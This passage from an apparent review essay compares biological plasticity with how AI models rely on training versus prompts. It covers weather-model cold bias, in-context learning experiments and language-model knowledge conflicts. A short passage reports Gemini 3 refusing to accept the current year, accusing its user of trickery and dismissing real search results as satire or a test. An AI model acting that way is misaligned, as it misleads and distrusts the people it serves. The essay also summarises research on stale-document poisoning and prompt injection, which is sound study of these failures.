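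As Dutch winters and springs warmed, the caterpillars began hatching more than ten days before there were leaves to eat. The moths' cue had moved further than the event it was supposed to predict. Natural selection then changed how fast the eggs develop at a given temperature, which brought hatching closer to when the oak buds opened. Responses to day length can evolve too. Nylin describes a pitcher-plant mosquito that now enters diapause at shorter day lengths, an inherited change that followed global warming.

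### White hares on bare ground

Snowshoe hares turn white in autumn and brown in spring, with day length as the main cue. The change takes weeks, and day length doesn't shift when the snow comes later, so the coat can fail to match the ground. The problem is similar to developmental mismatch, though the coat isn't strictly an early-life effect, because a hare moults twice a year throughout its life and any mismatch lasts for weeks rather than a lifetime.

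Snowshoe hares do little to correct a mismatch between their coat colour and the snow. In *Snowshoe hares display limited phenotypic plasticity to mismatch in seasonal camouflage*, Zimova, Mills and colleagues (2014) observed nearly 200 hares in Montana and found that the animals adjusted their spring moult only slightly to snow conditions. Hares that stood out against their background didn't change their behaviour to compensate.

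To measure the harm, Zimova, Mills and Nowak (2016), in *High fitness costs of climate change-induced camouflage mismatch*, fitted 186 hares with radio collars and compared their coats with the surrounding snow each week. Hares that contrasted completely with their background had 7 per cent lower weekly survival than hares that matched it. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from almost no effect to roughly twice as large. It also includes brown hares on snow, so it doesn't isolate the effect of turning white before snow falls.

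On average, each hare was badly mismatched for less than a week a year. Earlier projections for the same region were 39 to 68 days a year by the end of the century. With a 7 per cent reduction in survival each week, a hare completely mismatched for eight weeks would have only about 56 per cent of a matched hare's chance of surviving that period (0.93⁸ ≈ 0.56). Zimova and colleagues project steep population declines if hares do not adapt. They also found that hares in the same place moult at quite different times, which is variation that natural selection can act on.

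Turning white early isn't harmful everywhere. Oli, Kenney and colleagues (2023, *Does coat colour influence survival?*) analysed records of 4,494 hares in the Yukon, in north-western Canada, from 1977 to 2020, and found that hares that were whiter in autumn survived the winter better. When the population was growing, 57 per cent of mostly white hares survived from autumn to spring, compared with 37 per cent of mostly brown ones. Snow usually covers the ground there from October to May, so the brown hares may have been the mismatched ones. But the researchers had no data on the colour of the ground, and a white coat may also keep a hare warmer or be a sign of good condition.

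More recent photographs from the same region do show the background. *Seasonal coat-colour moulting phenology of snowshoe hares in a Yukon boreal forest* (Ghimirey, Kenney and colleagues, 2025) draws on photographs from 72 automatic cameras taken from 2016 to 2022. The average start of the autumn moult fell between 28 September and 3 October each year, with no trend, while mismatch between coat and ground tended to increase. Seven years is a short time to detect a trend in either.

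### Weather models that run cold

The same warming affects AI weather models. Most of them are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They learn to take the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predict its state some hours later. For longer forecasts, they use each prediction as the input for the next. Traditional models instead calculate each step from the equations of physics.

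A weather model's weights are fixed by its training years, but each forecast starts from current weather. The model is like a caterpillar that responds to today's temperature using a rule from the past. If the rule still holds, the model should produce a warmer climate when it starts from warmer weather.

Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, tested whether this happens in two weather models, NVIDIA's FourCastNet and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and in ACE2, a climate model that simulates the atmosphere over decades. They compared each model's winter (December to February) temperatures with ERA5 for all land except Antarctica and Greenland. The table gives average errors in kelvin (K), a unit the same size as a degree Celsius. Negative numbers mean a model was too cold.

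| Model | Training years | Winters tested | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | 1979–2015 | 2020–2025 | −0.35 K two days ahead, −0.45 K nine days ahead |
| Pangu-Weather | 1979–2017 | 2020–2025 | −0.26 K two days ahead, −0.07 K nine days ahead |
| ACE2 | 1940–1995, 2011–2019, 2021–2022 | 1996–2010 | −0.35 K |

All three models predicted temperatures that were too cold, most closely resembling those of 15 to 20 years before the forecast period. In the eastern United States, the lag was 20 to 25 years for the weather models and about 30 for ACE2. Pangu's small nine-day average understates its error, because the cold bias covered most of the world but not Asia.

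Landsberg and Barnes used a persistence forecast as a baseline, which assumes that the temperature in nine days will be the same as today's. Its average showed essentially no lag. This is almost guaranteed, because about 90 per cent of the days it uses are also days on which it is tested. The forecast would also be a poor guide to any particular day. But the result shows that current weather, which the weather models start from, contains enough information to get the average climate right.

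The lag formula from the flea model can illustrate the size of the shortfall, although Landsberg and Barnes don't explain it this way. If the climate has warmed by *d* since the average training year, and a model follows a fraction *b* of that warming, it falls short by (1 − *b*) × *d*. The weather models' training data centre on 1997 or 1998, about 25 years before the test. If warming were steady, a model whose climate was 15 to 20 years out of date would have followed only 5 to 10 of those 25 years of warming, so *b* would be 0.2 to 0.4. This fraction applies only to the long-term average, and the models follow day-to-day changes much more closely.

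Landsberg and Barnes attribute the cold bias to a pull towards the average of the training data. They summarise an earlier test by Rackow and colleagues (2024), who ran Pangu and two other AI weather models in the conditions of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. In general, the models were too warm for 1955, slightly too cold for 2023 and much too cold for 2049. This supports the explanation, because a constant cold bias would have made the models too cold for 1955 as well.

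Some of the measured bias could still come from the choice of data. The weather models started from an American analysis of current conditions, while the comparison used ERA5, and the two datasets may differ slightly. That can't explain the bias in ACE2, which started from ERA5. A cleaner test would train one copy of a model on each of two decades and test both copies on both decades, the same four-cell comparison described earlier for models that read forms.

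### Hot days, cold days and carbon dioxide

The two weather models made their largest errors at high temperatures. On the hottest tenth of the nine-day forecasts, FourCastNet was 0.91 K too cold and Pangu 0.34 K. On the coldest tenth, FourCastNet had almost no bias and Pangu was 0.12 K too warm. Landsberg and Barnes suggest that the models were trained on too few examples of modern heat. The training data contained two to three times as many temperatures at or below the recent cold threshold as at or above the recent hot one.

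Discounting extreme signals may also contribute. It reduces a model's average error, as it does for a flea with a noisy cue, but it makes forecasts too cool on hot days and too warm on cold days, even in a stable climate. Suppose FourCastNet had a general cold bias of 0.45 K, and discounting moved its forecasts 0.45 K towards the average at each extreme. They would then be 0.9 K too cold on the hottest days and about right on the coldest, which is very close to the result. This doesn't show that discounting is the cause, but the hot-day error alone is therefore weak evidence for a shortage of hot examples.

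ACE2 showed the opposite pattern, with a larger error on the coldest days. Landsberg and Barnes compared its errors with the warming between 1940–1979 and 1980–2022, and found that its predictions were most out of date where the climate had changed most. Over much of the Northern Hemisphere, the coldest winter temperatures had risen more than the warmest. ACE2's cold bias was also largest in North America, Europe and Russia, where winters had warmed especially fast, and smaller in summer, which had warmed less.

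This happened even though ACE2, unlike the two weather models, receives carbon dioxide concentration as an input. Its test also seems easier in one respect, because the concentrations lay within the range it had trained on. Carbon dioxide has risen steadily, and ACE2 had trained on years both before and after 1996–2010. Yet its simulated climate was biased toward its average training year, about 1975. Giving a model a relevant cue doesn't guarantee that it will learn to weight the cue correctly. Landsberg and Barnes conclude that a carbon dioxide input isn't enough to remove the bias, and mention other remedies, such as adding simulated future climates to the training data.

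### Better storm tracks, weaker winds

Newer models are much better than FourCastNet and Pangu. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with the main physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 178 tropical cyclones. The three were GenCast and FGN from Google DeepMind, and FourCastNet 3 from NVIDIA. All three are probabilistic models, which produce many possible forecasts for each storm.

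A model scored well on location if its forecasts gave a high probability to the place where the storm went. Among the 2025 storms that enough forecasts had detected, FGN scored better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90 per cent, and GenCast did so on 78 per cent. For 2021 to 2023, versions trained only on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble less often, with GenCast doing better on 68 per cent of storms and FourCastNet 3 on 58 per cent.

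The models were worse at predicting a storm's strength. In 2025, GenCast and FGN both underestimated peak winds at short and medium range, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference. ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. Developers had trained both AI models further on the European Centre's operational data, which has stronger winds, but their predictions remained close to ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues interpret this as a "lingering influence of pretraining data" (pretraining is the first and longest stage of training). They couldn't measure exactly how much difference the further training had made, because the storms and model versions differed between the two parts of the study.

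These weak winds have a different cause from the cold winters. ERA5 underestimates the winds even in storms from its own period, so a model that copies them would have been wrong even if the climate had never changed. This is closer to developmental constraint than to mismatch. It also shows that an early fault can at least partly persist through later training on better data.

Record-breaking weather is a harder test because, by definition, the training data contain nothing as extreme. Landsberg and Barnes cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues that AI models predict such events less well than traditional models do, and Chalumeau and colleagues treat this finding as one of the main reasons to doubt AI forecasts of extremes. Good storm tracks don't refute it, because a severe cyclone need not break any record. They also don't show whether the newer models still predict temperatures that are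 too low, because the cyclone study measured wind, pressure and position against recent data, not a lag in average temperature.

### How a model can be more accurate and still out of date

AI weather models may be accurate partly because of what their training data leave out. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the training dataset ERA5 omits the smallest and fastest motions of the atmosphere. In a physics-based model, errors in these motions grow quickly and spread to larger weather systems. An AI model can learn how the small motions usually affect the large ones without calculating the small motions themselves, so it avoids much of this error.

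One test of the idea used a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models trained on all the variables at the shortest time step forecast the slow variables about seven times less accurately than models trained on the slow variables alone at longer steps. Pangu showed a similar contrast. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version did so for only 2.0. The one-hour version also takes its own output as input 24 times as often, so its errors have more chances to build up.

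Knowing how a weather system usually moves can help a forecaster even if the air is now warmer than in the training data. A forecast's mean squared error is the square of its bias plus the variance of its remaining errors. For example, a physics-based model with no bias and an error standard deviation of 2.0 K would have a mean squared error of 4.0 K². An AI model that is 0.45 K too cold, but whose remaining errors have a standard deviation of 1.8 K, would have a lower mean squared error of about 3.4 K². The 0.45 K bias is FourCastNet's nine-day figure, and the standard deviations are invented.

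| | Physics-based model | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 2.0² = 4.00 | 0.45² + 1.8² = 3.44 |
| Hottest days, with an AI bias of 0.91 K | 2.0² = 4.00 | 0.91² + 1.8² = 4.07 |

The AI model is clearly better overall, because its smaller random errors more than make up for its bias, but it is slightly worse on the hottest days. A forecasting centre that compared only the overall scores would choose the AI model and might not notice that its heatwave forecasts had become less accurate.

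The bias also matters more over longer periods. If the AI model's random errors were independent from day to day, they would mostly cancel over the roughly 450 days in five winters, leaving an error in the average of less than 0.1 K. The cold bias would still be 0.45 K. An error of that size is negligible to someone deciding whether to wear a coat tomorrow, but serious in a model used to estimate how much winters have warmed.

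## When does a model rely on its training, and when on what it sees in use?

A language model can adjust to a change in the world without retraining if the prompt includes information about the change. Suppose a model learned the name of a country's prime minister during training, and a news article in the prompt names a successor. The model can answer from the article or from its weights.

Organisms should evolve plasticity where the environment varies and cues are reliable, and fixed traits elsewhere. Ku and colleagues tested whether transformers follow the same pattern, with in-context learning as the counterpart of plasticity and in-weight learning as the counterpart of fixed traits.

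### A sine wave and a set of characters

In the first task, the model had to predict points on a sine wave,

*f*(*x*) = *A* sin(*x* + φ),

where *A* sets the height of the wave and φ shifts it sideways. Each prompt gave ten points on the current wave and asked for the height at another position. The researchers varied cue reliability by adding random noise to the ten heights, with a variance between 0 and 1.5. They varied stability through a number α. At each training step, the new values of *A* and φ were α times the old values plus (1 − α) times a fresh random draw. With α = 0, every step brought an unrelated wave, and with α = 1 the wave never changed.

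The second task used the handwritten characters with hidden labels described in the first section. Each prompt showed two labelled characters and a third image to label, which always matched one of the two. The model could copy the label from the matching example or recall it from its weights. Each label in the prompt was correct with probability ρ, which ranged from 0.5 (chance) to 1. Here α was the correlation between a character's hidden label at one training step and at the next. At α = 0.95, each hidden label had a 2.5 per cent chance of flipping at every step.

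The models were small transformers with four layers. Each trained for 50,000 steps on 128 prompts per step.

A model's accuracy in training doesn't reveal which source it uses, because the prompt and the weights often indicate the same answer. Ku and colleagues therefore built test prompts from a task unrelated to the one the model was currently training on. They measured the model's error against the answer implied by the prompt, *E*(ICL), and against the answer implied by the current training task, *E*(IWL). The preference score is

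*S* = *E*(IWL) / (*E*(ICL) + *E*(IWL)).

Suppose the prompt implies a height of 0.8, the training task implies −0.4, and the model answers 0.6. The squared errors are 0.04 and 1.00, so *S* = 1.00/1.04 ≈ 0.96, and the model is relying almost entirely on the prompt. A score near 0 would mean it was relying on its weights. A score of 0.5 is harder to interpret, because it can come from a compromise between the two answers or from a model that is equally bad at both.

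### Stable worlds favour weights

The results mostly matched the biological prediction. As α approached 1, the models came to rely on their weights in both tasks. (One heading in the paper has this reversed, but the text beneath it and the graphs support the result given here.) When the environment was volatile and the cues were reliable, the models relied on their prompts.

In the character task, cue reliability mattered more than stability until α reached about 0.95. This may be because the model had little chance to memorise a label before it flipped. At α = 0.95, a label lasts 40 steps on average. With 128 questions per step spread over 1,623 characters, the model labels a given character only about three times in that period.

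The sine task tests stability less cleanly than the character task, because mixing each new draw with the old values also makes the waves less varied. Their variance settles at (1 − α)/(1 + α) of the variance of the fresh draws, which is one ninth at α = 0.8. A model could then do fairly well by learning the average wave, so its reliance on weights may reflect reduced variety as well as slower change. The character task avoids this problem because labels of 0 and 1 remain equally common at every α.

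When the labels in the prompt were always correct, the models kept using them even if the hidden labels never changed. By contrast, biologists expect selection to remove plasticity in a constant environment, because plasticity is a burden to maintain. Ku and colleagues suggest that maintaining in-context learning may be very little burden for a transformer, or that memorising all the labels may be too demanding. There may also be little pressure to memorise, since a model that copies perfect labels makes almost no errors for further training to correct.

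This persistence might not survive longer training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on 12,800 characters whose labels never changed and were always correct in the prompt. In-context learning appeared early, then declined in favour of another strategy between about 3 million and 20 million training prompts. Ku and colleagues' models were trained on 6.4 million prompts, so training may have stopped too soon for some of them to show the same decline. The two set-ups differ in other ways, though. Singh and colleagues also found that in-context learning lasted when the prompt contained the exact image the model had to label, rather than another drawing of the same character.

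### Genetic assimilation

A similar shift occurs in biology. In genetic assimilation, a trait that once appeared only in response to a cue becomes inherited and appears without the cue. In experiments published in 1953, Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to a burst of heat, which caused some of them to develop wings without cross-veins. He bred only from those flies and repeated the treatment over many generations. Eventually the lineage produced flies that lacked cross-veins even without the heat.

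Ku and colleagues saw a parallel in the character task when the hidden labels never changed. Early in training, the models copied labels from the prompt. Later they relied increasingly on their weights, unless the prompts were perfectly reliable.

In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the assimilation was only partial. Their models ended up with a hybrid strategy, in which the weights determined which label belonged to a character but the model could output that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt. When the right label was present, the models chose it over the other label 98.7 per cent of the time, even though the prompt attached it to the wrong character. When the right label was absent, they did barely better than chance.

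The sine task showed the opposite shift. At α = 0.8, the models relied first on their weights and later on their prompts, especially when the points in the prompt had little noise. Genetic assimilation doesn't explain this, because the flexible response replaced the fixed one.

### Why the order differs

Ku and colleagues explain both shifts by how hard each strategy is to learn. A model first adopts the easier one, and may later replace it with one that works better. Memorising 1,623 labels takes a long time, whereas matching two images and copying a label is fairly easy for a transformer. In the sine task, a single average wave is easy to store in the weights, but using the prompt is harder because the network has to learn a procedure for fitting a curve to ten points.

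They measured this cost by adding up a model's errors over the whole of training. The formal version, called prequential codelength, is

*L* = −Σ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*ₜ; θₜ₋₁).

Each term is a penalty based on the probability the model assigned to the right answer *y*ₜ before learning from it, and θₜ₋₁ is the model's weights at that point. If two models both eventually stop making errors, the one that stops sooner has the lower total.

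To measure how hard in-context learning was to learn on its own, the researchers used a volatile environment with perfect cues, where stored answers were useless. For in-weight learning, they used a constant environment with very poor cues. In-context learning was easier to learn for the characters and in-weight learning was easier for the sine waves, which matches the order in which the models adopted them.

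They then directly reduced how much the models had to learn by cutting the number of characters from 1,623 to 100. If characters come up at random, it takes about 13,000 draws on average to see all 1,623, but only about 520 to see all 100. The labels were very stable (α = 0.999) and the prompts 95 per cent reliable. Models trained on 1,623 characters relied on their prompts throughout, while those trained on 100 relied on their weights at first, with a score below 0.2, and switched to their prompts later. This is good evidence that the amount a model has to learn determines which strategy comes first.

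It doesn't explain why the models with 100 characters later switched to relying on prompts that were wrong 5 per cent of the time. The training schedule may be the reason, though Ku and colleagues don't discuss it. The program changed the weights less and less towards the end of training, while the labels kept flipping at the same rate. Labels stored in the weights would then have gone out of date, and an imperfect prompt would have become the better guide.

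*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) gives a related account of such transitions as a trade-off between how well a solution predicts and how complex it is.

### When there is too little time to learn

An organism may also do best with a fixed behaviour because it would die before it benefited from learning. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied this with a two-armed bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. One arm always pays 0. The other has an average payoff μ that is fixed for a lifetime of *T* pulls and drawn for each lifetime from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ. Individual payoffs vary around μ with standard deviation σₗ.

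The uncertain arm therefore loses money in most lifetimes and makes money in some. A larger σₚ means that it is worth having more often, and a larger σₗ means that the agent needs more pulls to find out. An agent that tries the uncertain arm *n* times and then settles on whichever arm looks better can expect a total payoff of

−*n* + E[(*T* − *n*) · μ · *p*(μ̂ > 0)],

where E stands for the average over lifetimes and μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ after exploring. The first term is the average loss from exploring, and the second is the benefit of what the agent learned.

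The effect of lifetime is easiest to see without noise, when a single pull reveals μ. That pull loses 1 on average. If σₚ = 2, the uncertain arm yields an average gain in 31 per cent of lifetimes, and knowing μ adds an average of 0.40 to the reward from each remaining pull. Exploring therefore increases expected total reward if the lifetime is at least 4 pulls. If σₚ = 0.5, the arm yields an average gain in only 2 per cent of lifetimes and knowing μ adds about 0.004 per pull, so the lifetime must be at least 237 pulls. Noise raises these minimum lifetimes because the agent has to explore for longer.

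Lange and Sprekeler calculated the best strategy for many combinations of σₗ and σₚ. The ratio of the two determined whether an agent should explore or always choose the safe arm, with a sharp boundary between the two strategies. Longer lifetimes widened the range of conditions in which exploring was best. If the agent couldn't learn fast enough to benefit, a fixed choice could be optimal even where adapting would otherwise have been very useful.

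They then trained recurrent neural networks on many simulated lifetimes. Training changed the weights between lifetimes, so within a lifetime a network could adapt only through its memory of earlier pulls and payoffs. The networks largely reproduced the calculated boundary between learning and not learning. Those on the non-learning side kept choosing the safe arm even in lifetimes when the other arm was better.

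Near the boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting conditions, under settings where exploring was slightly better than not exploring. Some never tried the uncertain arm, while others explored and learned. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted a similar strategy. Two models trained on the same task can therefore respond very differently to new evidence, and testing one may not reveal how the other behaves.

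In a second task, the networks moved through a small maze with a low reward in a fixed place and higher rewards in places that changed between lifetimes. Networks trained with short lifetimes went straight to the low reward, while those trained with longer ones searched for the higher rewards. The networks did worse the more the test lifetime differed from the training lifetime.

### Training in too stable a world

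In Ku and colleagues' conflict test, the weights hold one answer and the prompt supplies another, as can happen in deployment when the correct answer has changed since training. A model trained where answers never changed and prompts were sometimes wrong tended to keep giving the stored answer. Tests on held-out training data would not reveal this fault, because the stored answers would still be correct there.

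A network could observe the uncertain arm's payoff only by pulling that arm. Lange and Sprekeler's non-exploring networks never pulled it, so they also could not learn that it had become the better choice.

However, a stable world does not necessarily make a model ignore its prompt. When Ku and colleagues trained models in a constant world with perfectly reliable prompts, the models kept using the prompts, at least for as long as training lasted. The risk arises when answers stay the same and prompts are less reliable than memory. Developers could reduce it by including training examples in which memorized answers are wrong and the prompt is usually right.

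This inference goes well beyond the experiments, which used small models and artificial tasks. Internet text also differs from both tasks because it mixes facts that never change, facts that change every week, and facts that appear only once.

### From characters to biographies

*How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a setup closer to real language models. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on invented biographies of 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and degree subject. They then gave it biographies with altered details and recorded whether it answered from the biography or from its weights.

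When each person's details appeared only once per document, the model learned to recall them but not to read them from a prompt. When each document contained two differently worded versions of a biography, the model learned to do both. If a prompt then contradicted the training data, this second model followed the prompt, even for details it had learned with great confidence.

A small amount of error in the documents reversed this. The researchers altered 1 per cent of the details in the first version of each biography and left the second version correct. The model still relied on the prompt early in training, but it relied more on its weights as its recall improved. Copying from a text that is right 99 per cent of the time is a good strategy until recall is more accurate. The shift fits Ku and colleagues' finding that, in a constant world, their models kept using their prompts only when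 the prompts were perfectly reliable.

The shift also made the model worse at using prompts about people it had never encountered. By the end of training, its accuracy on them was 31.5 per cent, compared with 84.0 per cent for a model trained on data in which some people appeared far more often than others. The rare people seem to explain the higher accuracy, because the second model couldn't memorise them well and still had to use the prompt. When the prompt conflicted with its training data, this model relied on its weights for common people and on the prompt for rare ones.

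No fact changed during this training, so the experiment tested the effect of unreliable cues rather than a volatile world. But people who appeared rarely in training kept the prompt useful, much as changing labels do.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. The models relied on the prompt early in training and more on their weights later. At the end, the version with 6.9 billion parameters gave the stored answer in 87 per cent of conflicts and the prompt's answer in 5 per cent. After the researchers applied instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of carrying out users' requests, those figures changed to 18 and 78 per cent. A second model, OLMo-7B, shifted in the same direction. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't determine how a model will treat a prompt in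 deployment.

Training can also make a model depend too much on its prompt. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to answer exam questions, each with eight documents attached. When more of those documents were relevant, the models became better at using helpful documents, but they did worse without documents and were more easily misled by false ones. In a separate experiment with simple artificial tasks, longer prompts increased this dependence when their examples offered an easier solution than learning the rule. This agrees with Ku and colleagues' account of learning difficulty.

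### How current language models handle conflicts

Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that earlier research often found language models ignoring text that contradicted their stored knowledge. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that models relied more on stored knowledge in these conflicts as the prompt grew longer.

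Recent models usually accept a short statement that contradicts their training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film, and put a sentence with a false answer before each question. In a second version, the model first answered unaided and then saw the false sentence. A third version used 100 of the questions and instructed the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

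| Model | False sentence alone | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

For the first three, the instructions had a much larger effect than the choice of model. After answering for themselves, GPT-5.5 and Claude accepted the false sentence more often for obscure subjects (about 95 per cent of the time) than for famous ones (about 71 per cent). This resembles the difference between rare and common people in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly without help, so in many cases they had no correct answer to abandon.

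In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked models about events from before and after their training data ended. When a passage contained a false answer, GPT-5.1 repeated it for 43 per cent of the earlier events and 92 per cent of the later ones. For o4-mini, another OpenAI model, the figures were 34 and 81 per cent. The six models correctly answered 72 to 87 per cent of questions about later events when given a true passage, and at most 10 per cent without a passage.

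These models can therefore use news from after their training. However, most of the later questions were about events for which the models had no stored answer. A changed fact is a harder test, because the weights still hold the old answer.

Lai and Huang also found that telling the model to assess the passage's reliability, and then either answer from it or decline to answer, could backfire. For the earlier events, this instruction raised o4-mini's rate of false answers from 34 to 87 per cent. An instruction that warned of misleading passages and told the model to give priority to its own knowledge restored 82.5 to 98.9 per cent of the correct answers lost under the first instruction.

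The wording of a question can matter just as much. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 openly available models with false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often. But for Qwen3-14B, changing the question to a sentence beginning "Of course" shifted the rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. A single preference score, like the one Ku and colleagues used, would describe such a model poorly. Further training after pretraining had no consistent effect across models. It lowered the rate by 13 points on average in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 21 points in one version of Ministral-3, so Kim and colleagues' results with instruction tuning don't hold for every model.

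Some outdated answers come from a conflict within the weights. Training text covers many years, so a model can store the names of both a former office-holder and the current one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases in which four models of up to 8 billion parameters had stored the newer name but answered with the older one. Adding a date to the prompt produced the newer name in 61 to 81 per cent of these cases. But the researchers already knew which answers were outdated, and automatic methods for detecting such conflicts performed poorly.

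A model can rely on its training over evidence of the current date. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's pretraining data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet access at first. Its replies denied that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery until it gained access to current information. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user's account from February 2026, quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3 Pro treated genuine search results as satire, fiction or a test, although its final answers were usually sensible.

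One would expect this kind of failure after training in too stable a world, but the anecdotes don't establish the cause. A reader of the user's account suggested that the failure might be a side effect of Google's efforts to make the model resist prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in a text.

A model that readily accepts its prompt has the opposite problem when the prompt is out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They took questions that a model answered correctly unaided and gave it a genuine but outdated document. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given one such document with each question. Four open models answered correctly in 97 to 100 per cent of trials when given an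 up-to-date document, so they could use documents well but were poor at rejecting old ones.

In 50 cases, the researchers then kept the old document the same and changed only the date of the question, so that the guidance was valid on one date and obsolete on the other. Changing the date alone changed the answers only slightly. Once the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on whether the prompt gave this information in a sentence or a table. Smaller models improved less.

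## What does it cost to stay adaptable, and when should adapting stop?

Biologists use the term Darwinian demon for an imaginary organism that could keep adjusting forever without any drawback. It would never need to commit early, because it could change its phenotype whenever conditions changed, and an unreliable early cue would do it no lasting harm. Real organisms are much more limited. Some birds, for example, can learn new songs only in their first weeks, while others can do so all their lives.

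### Costs and limits

*Costs and Limits of Phenotypic Plasticity* (DeWitt, Sih and Wilson, 1998) divides the possible obstacles to plasticity into costs and limits. Plasticity has a cost if a plastic organism has lower fitness than a fixed one when both produce the same phenotype, and a limit if the plastic organism can't produce as good a phenotype as the fixed one.

They listed five costs:

- Maintenance costs come from keeping the machinery for sensing and responding, whether or not the organism uses it. Fawcett and Frankenhuis (2015), in *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, cite fruit flies that researchers bred for better learning. Their larvae survived less well under competition.
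- Production costs are the extra expense of making a trait in response to a cue rather than by default. Forming and keeping long-term memories, for instance, seems to make adult flies less resistant to starvation and drying out.
- Information costs are the time and energy an organism spends finding out about its environment. An animal that has to try several behaviours before settling on one takes longer than a specialist, and performs worse in the meantime.
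- Developmental instability means that plastic development hits its target less precisely. Water fleas that responded to the same cue might end up with spines of quite different lengths.
- Genetic costs arise when a gene that makes an organism plastic also harms another trait, or sits close to a harmful gene on the chromosome so that offspring tend to inherit both.

The limits of plasticity are easier to observe. A cue may be unreliable or irrelevant. For example, a young cuckoo that learned from its nest-mates what a mate looks like would court the wrong species. The response may also come too late. Some brown algae raise their chemical defences by about 20 per cent after an animal grazes on them, but this can take up to two weeks (Schneider 2022, *Characterization, costs, cues and future perspectives of phenotypic plasticity*). A plastic organism may also be unable to reach the extreme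 forms that a fixed one can, and a structure added late in development may work less well than one built in from the start.

The cost of plasticity is different from the cost of a particular phenotype, though the two are easy to confuse. Murren, Auld and colleagues (2015), in *Constraints on the evolution of phenotypic plasticity*, separate them by imagining three kinds of water flea. One always grows a short spine, another always grows a long one, and the third grows a long spine only when it detects predators. The table adds invented numbers of offspring.

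| Type of flea | Offspring without predators | Offspring with predators |
|---|---|---|
| Always short | 20 | 10 |
| Always long | 16 | 16 |
| Plastic | 19 | 15 |

Without predators, a long spine reduces a flea's offspring by four. This cost of the phenotype disappears when predators arrive. Plasticity reduces offspring by one in both environments, even where the flea never grows the long spine.

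With these numbers and a perfect cue, the plastic flea does best on average if predators live in between a sixth and three quarters of ponds. If plasticity reduced the number of offspring by three instead of one, one of the fixed types would always do at least as well. Quite small losses of offspring can therefore determine whether organisms should stay plastic, so it is important to measure them.

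### The missing costs

Experiments have found surprisingly little evidence of these costs. They usually raise the same set of genotypes in two environments and check whether the more plastic genotypes have lower fitness than others with the same trait value. Murren and colleagues describe a review of 536 such tests. More plasticity went with higher fitness in 262 tests, lower fitness in 262, and no difference in 12, an even split that a random variable would also give. More results were statistically significant than expected by chance, but this was true in both directions, and small samples and unpublished negative findings could explain it.

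Studies have found little cost of plasticity even in the water flea, the textbook example of costly plasticity. *Spatial and temporal heterogeneity alter the cost of plasticity in Pristionchus pacificus*, a study of nematode worms, cites an experiment on the water flea *Daphnia pulex* and midge larvae in which the ability to grow a defensive spine had a negligible cost. Another study compared the activity of more than 900 genes in water fleas that tolerate a wide range of salinity and in those that tolerate a narrow range. The more tolerant fleas used no more resources to make these genes' products.

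One explanation is that the costs are tiny. An experiment on *Bacillus subtilis*, a bacterium that can turn into a dormant spore when food runs out, supports this. Researchers kept five populations for 6,000 generations in conditions where making spores brought no advantage, and all five lost the ability. If the ability had been costly, selection should have removed it faster than random mutation alone would, but the researchers detected no such cost in four of the populations. Most of the populations seem to have lost the ability because mutations accumulated and selection no longer preserved it.

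Another explanation is that the costs are real but hidden. De Lisle and Rowe (2023), in *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs*, point out that individuals differ in condition, meaning the resources they have to spend. If plasticity is expensive, animals in good condition can afford more of it, and they also have more offspring for other reasons. De Lisle and Rowe write fitness in the test environment as

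*w* = μ + β_R·*R* + β₁·*z* + *C*·*b*,

where μ is a baseline, *R* is condition, *z* is the trait, *b* is plasticity and *C*, a negative number, is the effect of each unit of plasticity. They then let *b* rise with *R*.

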